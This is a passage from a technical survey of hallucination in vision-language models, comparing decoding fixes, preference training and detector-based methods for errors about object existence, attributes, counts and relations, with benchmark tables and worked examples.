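| SID | +1.28 | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| AvisC | +3.25 | 98.3% | 83.1% |

VCD also lowered accuracy on the three other models in this test, while SID and AvisC raised it on all of them. ICD raised accuracy on both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 but lowered it on both sizes of InstructBLIP. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5, SID corrected 288 wrong answers but made 81 correct ones wrong, while AvisC corrected 255 and made only 15 wrong. Tripling α raised AvisC's accuracy to 87.2% but reduced SID's to 77.2%, presumably because it also amplified SID's mistakes.

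CONCOR and Bendre and colleagues' test give consistent results for VCD. Their results for SID seem to conflict partly because the tests measure different things. CONCOR checks whether a method favours a backpack that is in the image over a zebra that isn't. On POPE, the answer depends on whether the backpack's score is high enough for a "yes", with no other object for comparison. A method that raises the scores of all objects, but raises them more for objects in the image, would do well on CONCOR and could still produce too many "yes" answers on POPE.

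CONCOR's accuracy figures also have a weakness, because Chen and colleagues removed the constraint but still sampled the answers. Suppose the true object's logit is 1.0 higher than its only rival's, so that sampling chooses it 73% of the time. If the degraded run has no preference between them, the subtraction doubles the lead to 2.0 and raises the probability to 88%. Accuracy improves, but greedy decoding would have chosen the true object without the subtraction. Some of the gains for ICD, SID and AvisC may come from sharpening probabilities in this way. SID's accuracy is lower with a larger α, which suggests that the method does more than sharpen probabilities.

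Chen and colleagues regard AvisC's gain as genuine because the model identified more of the objects that were present and also answered "yes" for fewer absent ones. The table compares their POPE results, all obtained with sampling, with a greedy-decoding result calculated from Bendre and colleagues' counts for the same model and the same 9,000 questions.

| Method | Present objects found | Absent objects accepted | Accuracy |
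|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% |
| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% |
| ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% |
| Greedy, no subtraction | 76.7% | 5.8% | 85.5% |

Greedy decoding did better than AvisC on both kinds of question. An improvement on both is good evidence that a method isn't simply pushing the model towards "yes", but the improvement could still come from less random sampling. A fairer test would combine AvisC with greedy decoding, which might do better still.

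Being able to choose the right object also doesn't guarantee better captions. When Chen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe AMBER's images, AvisC left CHAIR almost unchanged, at 10.7% compared with a baseline of 10.6%. SID reduced it to 8.0% and slightly increased coverage. But Peng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both measured about 8% for the same model with no fix, so Chen and colleagues' high baseline may explain much of SID's improvement.

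AvisC's captions may be poor partly because contrastive decoding also changes the words around the objects. Chen and colleagues had the unaltered model continue descriptions whose openings were written with each method. AvisC's openings raised the hallucination rate of the continuations from 21.3% to 23.3%, a larger increase than any other method's openings caused. In a separate test with 120 images, they added a passage full of adjectives but no new objects. The share of continuations with an invented object rose from 20.0% to 31.7%, mainly because the continuations mentioned more objects. The share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image hardly changed (23.7% against 24.1%).

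### Higher on POPE, lower on AMBER

If VCD mainly pushes the model towards "yes", it should improve performance on POPE's COCO questions when the model is too cautious, as it is on the random set. It should hurt performance on AMBER, where the correct answer to every existence question is "no".

The published results fit this prediction. Peng and colleagues found that VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5's existence F1 by 1.3 points, which corresponds to a drop in accuracy from 70.1% to 68.2%, or about 90 more absent objects accepted. The share of absent objects accepted also rose by about the predicted amount, 1.9 percentage points on AMBER and 2.3 points in Chen and colleagues' POPE test.

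A push towards "yes" doesn't explain all of VCD's results on AMBER. It should also lower F1 on questions about an object's state, such as its colour, because AMBER's F1 counts correct "no" answers, but Peng and colleagues found that F1 rose by 4.1 points. The push may vary with the kind of question, since noise that hides a small object might still leave a large patch of colour visible.

The other variants would be a stricter test. On POPE, ICD made the model answer "yes" for fewer absent objects, and SID made it do so for more. If those shifts carry over, ICD should raise AMBER's existence score and SID should lower it, even though SID is much better than ICD at favouring the real object in CONCOR. Chen and colleagues used AMBER only for captions, so their results don't test this prediction.

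## Attributes: language habits and training on examples of the error

A vision-language model can recognise an object and still get its colour wrong. As with the blue banana, a language habit may have outweighed the visual evidence, or the encoder may have missed the colour. The model may also have made a binding error, giving the object the colour of something else, as when a picture shows a red car next to a blue bus and the model reports a blue car.

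### Telling the causes apart

The clearest evidence of language habits comes from Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' tests with oddly coloured objects. Probes could read the true colour even when the model answered wrongly. The visual information needed to judge whether an object is present is often available too. *NoLan* (2026) reports that CLIP could detect with high accuracy whether an object was present in POPE images where LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated.

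Jing and colleagues found CLIP less reliable on attributes. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes CLIP as weaker on fine detail than DINOv2, an encoder built purely for vision. That paper also found that the choice of encoder changes which errors a model makes. For example, a model whose encoder had learned to read text hallucinated much less on text than on other tasks.

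Studies that trace errors through a model's components often leave out attributes. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found separate pathways for visual grounding and for hallucination in five models, but tested only existence questions because they have fewer confounding factors.

Attribute errors also come from a tendency to answer "yes". When Jing and colleagues replaced the picture with a correct written list, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA had an F1 of 75.92% on questions such as "Is the dog red in the image?" If "yes" was the correct answer to half of the questions, the model's F1 and accuracy imply that it said "yes" to all of those and to 63% of the rest. With pictures, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA said "yes" to about 97% of the questions where that was correct and 85% of those where it was wrong.

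This test can't isolate binding errors, because Jing and colleagues chose the false attributes at random. A better test would include questions such as whether the car is blue when only the bus next to it is blue.

Jing and colleagues also tried to repair each part of LLaVA-1.5 separately. For the encoder, they used GPT-4 to add absent objects to captions or remove real ones, then trained CLIP to prefer the original captions. For the language model, they marked two objects in a picture with boxes and trained the system to describe the objects' attributes and relations. For the connector, they added a training stage that pulls the converted image features towards the vectors of the matching caption. The table gives the unaltered model's accuracy and the change in points for each repair.

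| | POPE random | POPE adversarial | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.42 | 85.13 | 64.67 | 67.57 |
| Encoder | +0.38 | +0.74 | +3.00 | −0.57 |
| Training on boxed objects | +0.35 | +0.40 | +4.34 | +2.18 |
| Connector | +1.14 | −0.56 | −0.41 | +2.03 |

The first two repairs helped attributes far more than existence, even when measured by the share of errors removed. Training on boxed objects removed about 12% of the attribute errors and 3% of the existence errors on each POPE set. This training didn't replace CLIP, so CLIP's features must have contained some detail that the language model wasn't using. Two other versions of the connector repair lowered attribute accuracy, by 0.8 and 3.7 points.

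### Training on false premises

A model that agrees too readily needs training examples in which the right response is to disagree. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early dataset of this kind, LRV-Instruction, which has 400,000 instructions, including some that assume something false about the picture.

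GPT-4 wrote the instructions without seeing the pictures. It worked from the descriptions in Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people had located and described about 21 regions per image. The researchers asked GPT-4 for misleading instructions that gave existing objects the wrong attributes, and for the reason each instruction was wrong. If a description is "a woman wearing a yellow dress", GPT-4 might write "Describe the woman in the blue dress" and explain that her dress is yellow. The vision-language model learns to give this explanation as its answer. Other false instructions mention absent objects and activities, or change facts such as the country named in a chart.

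GPT-4 could make binding errors while writing the data. It might treat "woman wearing a long dress" and "woman wearing a yellow dress" as two women when both descriptions referred to the same one, so the researchers told it that heavily overlapping regions may show the same object. Ten annotators checked 500 examples and found 85% of the answers acceptable.

The mixture of true and false premises in the training data also matters. A model trained only on true premises handled under 10% of false ones correctly, while a model trained only on false premises handled 10% of true ones correctly. An equal mixture gave the best balance, with 92% accuracy on true premises and over 80% on false ones.

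The main test model was the 7-billion-parameter mPLUG-Owl. Its F1 scores on AMBER were:

| | Existence | Attribute | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl, original | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| mPLUG-Owl, trained on LRV-Instruction | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Training improved mPLUG-Owl on all three types, and most on existence. The last two rows compare two different models, so the gap between them doesn't show the effect of training. The trained mPLUG-Owl scores higher than LLaVA-1.5 on attributes (0.70 against 0.64) and relations (0.69 against 0.65), and slightly lower on existence.

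Much of that improvement could come from the model answering "no" more often. mPLUG-Owl's original F1 of 0.29 on existence means it rejected only 17% of the absent objects. Always answering "no" would score 1.00, about 0.67 and about 0.58 on the three types.

MME is a better check, because a constant answer scores only 50. mPLUG-Owl's score rose from 55 to 165 on colour, from 120 to 165 on existence, from 50 to 112 on count and from 50 to 87 on position. The model therefore learned to tell right colours from wrong ones. Liu and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained only the language model, so the visual features must already have contained the colour information.

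MiniGPT-4 gained much less on colour, rising from 75 to 97, while its existence score rose from 68 to 115. The researchers trained only a single layer of MiniGPT-4, between the visual features and the language model. This may have limited how much training could change a language habit, though the two models differ in other ways too.

Training on false premises may not explain all of the improvement. LRV-Instruction also covers 16 kinds of task, and it replaced a less varied dataset in mPLUG-Owl's training. Accuracy on MME questions with the answer "no" rose from 55% to 78%, but it also rose from 62% to 69% on questions with the answer "yes".

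Wrong attributes also remained harder than absent objects. GPT-4 graded answers to new false instructions on a scale from 0 to 10. mPLUG-Owl's average score rose from 4.20 to 8.90 on instructions that mentioned something absent, and from 2.46 to 6.50 on those that gave a real object the wrong attribute.

### How preference training uses a pair of answers

Instruction data give the model an answer to copy. Preference training also gives it an answer to avoid. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

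loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer for a particular picture and prompt, and π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how closely the model must stay to the original.

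Suppose the picture shows a black banana. The model initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to the preferred answer, "The banana is black", and 0.6 to the rejected answer, "The banana is yellow". Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer to 0.4 and lowers that of the rejected answer to 0.3. The ratios are now 2 and 0.5, and the difference between their logarithms is 1.386. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to −log σ(0.139) = 0.626. Greedy decoding would now choose "black".

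Both answers open with "The banana is", so the probabilities of those words cancel out. A mistake that opens both answers cancels out in the same way. If a picture shows a black dog with a ball, a pair might be "The brown dog has a ball" and "The brown dog has a frisbee". Training on this pair teaches the model about the ball but does not directly discourage it from saying "brown".

The choice of pairs can also remove attributes from the data altogether. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) labels the answer with the lower CHAIRi score as preferred and discards pairs with indistinguishable scores. It would discard the two banana sentences because they mention the same object and so would have the same score.

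Even a preference pair about colour may not teach a model to look at the picture. If the picture shows a black banana, the model could reduce the loss by learning to call every banana black. Adding a picture of a yellow banana, with "yellow" as the preferred answer, would be a simple safeguard. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, argue that existing pairs often take no account of the image. They instead build pairs from the model's own answers to target its perception of detail and its robustness to visual changes.

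### SENTINEL's training pairs

SENTINEL, the method with the most even gains in the earlier comparison on AMBER, builds its pairs one sentence at a time. The model writes several versions of the next sentence in a description. A parser splits each version into triplets, and a program extracts the objects. In Peng and colleagues' example, "A little black cat sits on a chair next to a table" yields cat, chair and table.

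Two detectors then search the picture for each object. A sentence counts as hallucinated if both miss the same object, and as correct if both find every object. SENTINEL ignores objects on which the detectors disagree. It pairs a correct sentence with a hallucinated one, adds the correct one to the description and repeats the process for the next sentence. Training the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 required only 8,600 pairs.

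These details matter for existence errors. Peng and colleagues reduced the share of responses with an invented object from 52.7% to 4.3% on Object HalBench, a caption test similar to CHAIR. The share fell only to 10.3% when they treated disputed objects as real, to 10.1% when they compared whole captions, and to 14.3% when they continued from hallucinated sentences. They argue that one invented object makes others more likely later in the description, so training should correct the first one.

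However, no step checks the word "black", so the sentence can be preferred even if the cat is white. SENTINEL's modest gains on attributes must therefore be a side effect of training on objects. Jing and colleagues' encoder repair had a similar side effect. GPT-4 changed only the objects in the captions, but accuracy rose most on attributes. Training a model or encoder to compare objects with the picture more closely may also help it capture or use more of their colours and shapes.

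### Training pairs about attributes and relations

Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, used a model's short answers to judge its longer ones. LLaVA-1.5 wrote three responses to each prompt, then answered yes/no questions about the claims in them. The response with fewer "no" answers became the preferred one. For captions, the yes/no questions covered only whether objects existed. For answers to questions about a picture, the yes/no questions also covered claims about attributes and relations, which GPT-4 extracted.

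The model is a less reliable judge of attributes and relations than of existence. Han and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that LLaVA-1.5's "no" was right 94% of the time for existence, 80% for attributes and 77% for relations. The method can also miss errors caused by language habits, because a model that writes "a yellow banana" out of habit may also say "yes" when asked whether the banana is yellow.

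The table shows the accuracy on AMBER that Han and colleagues report for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 after this and four other forms of preference training.

| Method | Source of preferences | Existence | Attribute | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 71.5% | 72.0% | 73.9% |
| AMP-MEG | Rules | 56.6% | 73.3% | 67.1% |
| BPO | Rules | 72.6% | 69.6% | 48.6% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | People | 62.6% | 66.3% | 51.5% |
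| RLAIF-V | A larger model | 90.4% | 68.4% | 51.4% |
| Han and colleagues | The model itself | 91.7% | 76.5% | 64.5% |

All five methods lowered accuracy on relations, and three scored below the about 59% that always answering "yes" would get. RLAIF-V raised existence accuracy by nearly 19 points but lowered attribute accuracy by 3.6 points. Gains on existence therefore don't reliably transfer to other error types.

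With Han and colleagues' own method, the model gave about 990 more correct answers on existence and 340 more on attributes, but about 160 fewer on relations. Relation F1 still rose slightly, from 65.6% to 67.0%, because the model answered "no" more often. The published precision and recall imply that its share of "no" answers to relation questions rose from 34% to about 65%, although "no" was correct for only about 41% of them.

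The same method worked much better for relations on LLaVA-NeXT, a later model. Accuracy on relations rose from 68.6% to 77.6%, with gains in both precision and recall, but accuracy on attributes rose only from 76.5% to 78.4%. The effect on an error type evidently depends on the model as well as the training pairs.

Adding pairs about attributes and relations brought little or no gain in overall accuracy. In a separate comparison, LLaVA-1.5's overall accuracy on AMBER rose from 73.5% to 79.0% with the caption pairs, which concern only existence, to 75.1% with the question-answering pairs, and to 80.4% with both. When Han and colleagues added attribute and relation claims to the caption pairs, accuracy was 78.9%, and the share of descriptions with an invented object rose from 12.5% to 15.2%. They suggest that the model's less reliable answers about these claims made the ranking worse. They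 give only overall scores for this comparison, so a loss elsewhere could have offset a gain on attributes.

### From object words to attributes

Another approach is to train a separate detector to find the errors. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, estimate the probability that each object word in a caption is correct. Their detector combines two estimates. The first, f, relies mainly on the model's attention to the image and its confidence in the word. The second, g, uses only the word's position and how often the caption has mentioned the object, because invented objects tend to appear late and only once. The combined probability is:

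p = fg / (fg + (1 − f)(1 − g))

If f is 0.3 and g is 0.9, for example, p is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. GPT-5 then edits the caption to remove the objects the detector marks as invented. With greedy decoding, this reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs from 51.6% to 17.6%.

To catch attribute errors, a detector has to check the object and attribute together. In "a blue car", for example, the image may contain a car, but the blue vehicle may be a bus. Zohrabi and colleagues therefore propose making predictions for object-attribute pairs instead of single object words, and for pairs of objects when checking relations. For AMBER's yes/no questions, they ran the detector on the model's answer and used its prediction to choose the final answer.

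A detector raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 75.1% to 88.1% on attributes and from 67.4% to 81.2% on relations. A similar detector raised it from 86.8% to 90.7% on POPE's COCO questions. The larger gains on attributes and relations suggest that the model's internal signals often distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even when the model answers wrongly. They are evidence against the idea that attribute errors come mainly from details the encoder missed.

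Some of the gain may have other sources. A detector trained on labelled answers can learn regularities in the questions, or correct a tendency to say "yes" or "no" too often. The starting accuracy on relations was also 6.5 points lower than the 73.9% in Han and colleagues' table.

Yes/no questions also make correction unusually easy, because rejecting one answer leaves only the other. In a caption, a detector might find that "yellow" is wrong for the banana, and an editor could delete the word, but replacing it with "black" would require looking at the picture again.

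## Counts: why changing token scores is not enough and detectors help

To count the chairs in a room, a model has to find every chair, tell them apart so that it counts each one once, and turn the total into a number word. A question about existence requires much less, since finding one chair is enough to answer "yes". Counting can fail at any of these steps. The encoder may merge two overlapping chairs, the model may lose track of which chairs it has counted, or it may reach the right total but produce the wrong word.

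In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested some of these abilities separately, using drawings of geometric shapes. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the right total in 193 of 200 drawings, which contained 19 shapes on average. When shown a single shape cut out of a drawing and asked whether it was a particular kind, such as a parallelogram, it was right 95.9% of the time. But when asked how many shapes of one kind, such as isosceles triangles, were in a drawing, it was right only 72.0% of the time.

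The researchers conclude that most of the errors come from a "reference gap" rather than from missed or misread shapes. They mean that the model has no stable way to refer to each shape while it reasons. These figures are weaker support than they seem, because small error rates add up over many shapes. If a model misjudged each shape 4.1% of the time, independently, it would judge all 19 correctly in only about 45% of drawings. Many shapes are easier to judge, since a circle is plainly not a parallelogram, but misread shapes could still explain much of the shortfall.

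In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, the researchers printed a number above each shape and asked the same questions. Accuracy rose by 6.0 to 17.5 percentage points across five models. Shading the shapes added only 1.7 points on average, and grid lines lowered accuracy by 4.1, so extra marks alone don't explain the benefit. GPT-5.4 mini, which mostly used vague descriptions such as "on the left side", gained about 17 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which often numbered the shapes in its own answers, gained about 6. Claude Opus 4.7 also gained about 6 but still got more than a fifth of the drawings wrong. Losing track is therefore a cause of miscounting, but probably not the only one.

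### Is the right number already in the model?

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested counting with pictures of Go boards, where the task was to count the black stones and ignore the white ones. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy fell sharply above five black stones and was close to zero at fifteen. Yet a probe on the visual features recovered the number of black stones with an average error of less than 0.1.

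However, that probe estimated the presence of black stones at each visual token, and the researchers added up the results themselves. The experiment shows that the features captured every stone, but not that the model ever represented the total.

A small model that Pang and colleagues trained from scratch offers some evidence that a model can represent a rough total that it can't state. Its training included pictures with up to 49 stones and text with up to 99 characters to count. It never gave the right number for pictures with 50 to 99 stones, and often answered "49". But it was over 70% accurate at judging whether such a picture and a piece of text contained equal numbers of items, when guessing would give 50%.

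Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counting Circuits* against relying on probes here, because a probe can exceed 99% accuracy on simple synthetic pictures before the model has processed them. They instead made pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of dots, such as three and five, and ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one picture while copying in hidden states from its run on the other.

Up to about layer 15 of 28, copying the image tokens' states from the other picture switched the answer to that picture's number. That effect then faded, and by layer 23 the state of the last prompt token had the strongest influence. The number therefore passes from the image tokens to the last token, where the model produces its answer. However, this traces the number the model will give, which may not be the right one.

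In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for the correct count inside four models, using synthetic pictures of one to nine objects. Most of the probes scored above 80%, but InternVL2-1B answered only 24% to 30% of the questions correctly.

They then shifted this model's hidden states away from its own answer and towards the true one, along directions that a probe had identified. On one set of pictures, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%. Random shifts of the same size didn't help, which shows that these particular directions affect the model's answers. The method can't correct answers in practice, because it needs the true count to choose a direction.

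### Choosing between "four" and "five"

Methods that adjust token scores usually rely on a difference between the answer the picture supports and the answer the model would expect from text alone. The blue banana and the three-legged ostrich both create this difference, but text gives little reason to expect four chairs in a room rather than five.

Suppose a picture shows five chairs, and the model's logits are 2.0 for "four" and 1.9 for "five". Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) doubles these logits and subtracts the logits for a noisy version of the picture. If both words have a logit of 1.0 for the noisy version, the results are 3.0 for "four" and 2.8 for "five". The wrong word is still ahead, and its lead has grown from 0.1 to 0.2.

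The noise may also hide some of the chairs and so favour smaller numbers. With noisy logits of 1.5 for "four" and 0.5 for "five", the results after the subtraction are 2.5 and 3.3, and the model correctly answers "five". But the subtraction would also push the model towards "five" if there were only four chairs. So it would help a model that overlooks objects and harm one that counts them twice. This may be one reason VCD's effect on count scores varies so much between tests.

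Close calls like this seem common. In Che and colleagues' pictures of one to ten dots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the exact number 76.1% of the time and came within one 96.2% of the time, so about 84% of its errors were off by one. The hidden states for up to four dots formed separate clusters, while those for larger numbers overlapped. If the states for seven and eight dots are nearly the same, giving the image more weight won't help the model tell them apart.

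### Counts that improved without new evidence

Some methods that adjust token scores have still improved counts. GACD improved them on AMBER's number questions. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Model with Depth and Spatial-Aware Key-Value Refinement* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that OPERA, another decoding method, raised LLaVA-1.5's count score on MME from 143.33 to 160.00 and three other models' scores by 5 points each. A single extra correct answer could produce a 5-point gain.

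Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence that changing token scores can improve counting. In *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, they retrained only the output layer, the part of a model that turns the last hidden state into logits. This changed only the token scores, yet accuracy rose by up to 21% on synthetic pictures and also improved on real photographs. VCD applies a fixed rule, whereas the new output layer learned from labelled examples which hidden states go with which number. It could learn this only because those states already carried some information about the count.

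Asking the model to count again can also help. El-Shangiti and colleagues trained a detector to predict from the hidden states when an answer was wrong. The system then told the model that its answer was "definitely wrong" and asked for the correct count. The largest gain was 15.6 points, for InternVL2-4B.

Part of such a gain could come from guessing. With nine possible counts, ruling out one wrong answer leaves eight, so a guess would be right one time in eight. InternVL2-1B initially got about 74% of the answers wrong on the same set of pictures. If the detector had caught every error and the model had then guessed, accuracy would have risen by about 9 points, compared with the actual rise of 5.3.

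Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 66.95% to 77.49% on its hardest set, more than guessing can explain, since perfect error detection followed by guessing would have added only about 4 points. The model seems to have had usable evidence that its first answer didn't reflect. But asking again about every answer, right or wrong, produced the same 77.49%, so the error detector saved computation without making the answers more accurate.

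Training on very simple pictures improves counting in photographs to some extent. Che and colleagues trained three models on 8,000 pictures of dots and polygons, directing the models' attention towards the objects and sharpening the attention components that matter for counting. On PixMo-Count, a set of real photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 58.75% to 66.98% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 58.79% to 64.15%. LLaVA-1.5, an older model, gained less than a point. Its visual features may lack the necessary detail, although the three models also differ in other ways.

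### Giving the model a detector's list

An object detector can supply what the model lacks because it marks each object separately. *GroundCount* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) runs a fast detector called YOLOv13x on the picture and adds its findings to the question as text. Each line gives an object's name, number and rough location, and the detector's confidence, as in "person 2 upper-center: 0.93". The list serves much the same purpose as the numbers printed above the shapes, but a program has to find the objects first.

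The researchers tested five small models on yes/no questions from the PhD benchmark, such as whether a picture contains two bowls. The detector alone scored 72.8%.

| Model | Accuracy alone | With the detector's list | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | 74.7% | 81.3% | +6.6 |
| R-4B | 73.7% | 79.9% | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 69.4% | 75.6% | +6.2 |
| Molmo2-4B | 67.4% | 74.9% | +7.5 |
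| InternVL3.5-1B | 64.0% | 62.5% | −1.5 |

Ovis2.5-2B did better with the list than it or the detector did alone, so it must have combined the two sources. Molmo2-4B ended only 2.1 points above the detector, and copying the detector's count could explain most of its gain. InternVL3.5-1B scored about 10 points lower than it would have by copying the detector's count. Chen, Shao and colleagues suggest that the list disrupts how this model checks its own reasoning.

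The list helps only if it is accurate. The detector normally reports objects with a confidence of at least 0.5. When the researchers lowered this threshold to 0.3, the list included more false detections, and accuracy fell by 15.0 points for Ovis2.5-2B and 16.9 for Molmo2-4B. Both models then did worse than with no list. Incorrect descriptions of a picture also misled the five models, lowering their counting accuracy by 16 to 34 points.

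A high threshold can instead leave real objects off the list. In the paper's example, a photograph of young people skateboarding, the list includes only one skateboard because the detector wasn't confident enough about two others. A model that relied on the list would undercount the skateboards.

The detector takes about 0.1 seconds, and Ovis2.5-2B's average response time fell from 10.0 to 7.8 seconds because the model spent less time rechecking the picture. Feeding the detector's internal features into the model instead of a written list reached only 78.0%, even after the main parts of the system were retrained.

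### Checking the answer against the picture

*Kestrel* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses outside evidence to check a model's answer after the model has given it. The model answers a yes/no question and writes a claim that can be checked, such as "there are three cups". SAM3, a program that outlines every instance of a named object, then outlines the cups in the picture, and the number of outlines becomes the count. The model judges the claim using only this evidence. It changes its answer only if the evidence is strong enough, and it can repeat the process up to three times.

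On MME's count questions, Kestrel raised both Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B from 175.00 to 186.67, the best score of any method in the comparison. If each score comes from a single run, MME's scoring formula implies that 186.67 corresponds to four wrong answers out of 60, and 175.00 to either five or seven.

VCD and OPERA both scored 180.00 on Qwen3-VL-8B, which means each gave four or six wrong answers. Kestrel gave four, so it may have answered no more questions correctly than these two methods, which use no outside evidence. It scored higher partly because MME gives extra credit when both answers about an image are right. Kestrel's four errors must have come from two images, with both answers wrong for each, as would happen if the check had produced the wrong number.

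Checking with outside tools doesn't always help. Woodpecker, an earlier correction system, lowered InternVL3.5-8B's count score by 8.33 points. Mao and colleagues' table lists a 1.67-point gain for Qwen3-VL-8B, but the scores themselves show a 1.67-point loss.

Kestrel is also slow. On POPE's COCO questions, it averaged 18.75 seconds each, about 24 times as long as the 0.78 seconds Qwen3-VL-8B took alone. It raised accuracy by 2.1 points. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this delay could rule it out for uses that need quick answers.

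### Using depth to separate objects

Lee and colleagues' own method, DSCR, adds information about distance. It could in principle help a model count overlapping objects, such as elephants in a herd, because a sudden change in distance often marks an object's edge.

A separate program first estimates how far away each part of the picture is. DSCR then changes the keys and values that the model stores for its visual tokens. Attention uses keys to find relevant tokens and values to carry their content. DSCR replaces each key with a weighted average of the others:

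new key for patch j = sum over all other patches i of (weight of i for j × key of i)

The weight is larger when two patches are at a similar depth and close together in the picture. The values change in the same way. This is meant to make patches from the same object more alike and patches from different objects less alike.

MME count scores rose on all four models tested:

| Model | Unaltered | DSCR | OPERA |
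|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 143.33 | 160.00 | 160.00 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 153.33 | 156.67 | 158.33 |
| Qwen-VL | 145.00 | 155.00 | 150.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 160.00 | 165.00 | 165.00 |

OPERA uses no depth information but matched or beat DSCR on three of the four models, so these results give little reason to think that depth helped. Combining DSCR with VCD also returned LLaVA-1.5 to 143.33, its score with neither method.

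With the published settings, patches at the same depth get a depth weight of 1, but even the nearest and farthest points in a picture get about 0.43. Averaging this broadly seems unlikely to keep individual objects separate. Two people standing side by side would be especially hard to tell apart, because they are close in both depth and position.

Lee and colleagues say that changing the keys and values adds negligible overhead. The method needs no training, but it must run the depth program on each picture.

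### Crowded scenes and unfamiliar objects

Leading models still make many counting errors. On *HoloCount* (July 2026), a benchmark that covers many kinds of counting, the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had the highest average score, 76.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.7%.

Objects in crowded scenes are harder to count. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number for 49.0% of HoloCount's dense pictures, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within 5% of the right number for 79.0% of them, but its average error was about 10 objects, so some of its answers must have been far off. Claude Opus 4.7 also became less accurate as the number of geometric shapes in a drawing increased. When it only had to count all the shapes, it was right for every drawing with up to 20, but for only 18 of the 22 with 31 to 40 and one of the three with more than 40.

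Neither GroundCount nor Kestrel reports separate results for such scenes, so it is unclear how much detectors would help with them. Objects that hide one another are hard for detectors too, and GroundCount's list would grow by a line for each object found.

Unfamiliar objects are another problem for GroundCount. A standard YOLO detector recognises only the kinds of object it was trained on, so it would not detect isosceles triangles. The paper's example photographs come from COCO, which developers commonly use to train such detectors, so the test may overstate how widely useful the method is.

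SAM3 accepts the name of any object, so Kestrel can handle a wider range of objects. But Kestrel's instructions for count questions tell the model to search for a single noun and leave out words for colour and position. If someone asked whether there were two red cups on a table, SAM3 would count all the cups.

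## Relations: position, action and the use of attention

A model can name every object in a picture correctly and still be wrong about how they relate. Spatial relations concern where things are, as in "the dog is under the table". Action relations concern what one thing does to another, as in "the man is riding the horse". A check for invented objects catches neither kind of error, because "the dog is under the table" and "the dog is on the table" mention the same two objects.

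In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) tested 18 models on sets of photographs in which only the spatial relation changes. All of them did poorly. BLIP came close to human performance on a general test of questions about pictures but scored only 56% on these photographs. *VALSE* (2021) includes a similar test for actions, which swaps the participants in the caption. If a man is shouting at a woman, the model has to reject a caption that says the woman is shouting at the man.

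Spatial relations also depend on depth and point of view. A distant object can look lower than a near one that is really beneath it. Liu, Emerson and Collier (2022), in *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, collected more than 10,000 examples of 66 spatial relations. People could score above 95%, while the best models of the time reached about 70% and mostly failed on relations involving an object's orientation, such as "facing".

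### How common relation errors are

Wu and colleagues' Tri-HE benchmark, which splits answers into (object, relation, object) triplets, contains 300 photographs and 1,226 questions. GPT-4V wrote the questions, and three people checked them. Each question requires some inference, such as working out the season from people's clothes.

In Tri-HE's main comparison, with GPT-4 as the judge, five of the seven models made more relation errors than object errors. For LLaVA-1.5, 22.03% of triplets had a wrong relation and 18.63% had a wrong object. Among its triplets with the right objects, about 27% had a wrong relation. *Geo3R* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes a much wider gap between relation and object errors to Tri-HE, 24.8% against 12.4%, but Tri-HE's own table doesn't support it.

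The finding also depends on which model judges the answers. GPT-4 found more relation errors than object errors in the answers of InternLM-XComposer2 (20.58% against 18.25%). When Wu and colleagues used Llama 3.3 instead, the relation rate fell to 12.46% and the object rate rose to 19.29%. Llama 3.3 found more object errors than relation errors in all four models it judged in this comparison, including the newer Qwen2.5-VL. GPT-4's judgments agreed better with people's, but the people rated each answer as a whole and didn't separate the two types of error.

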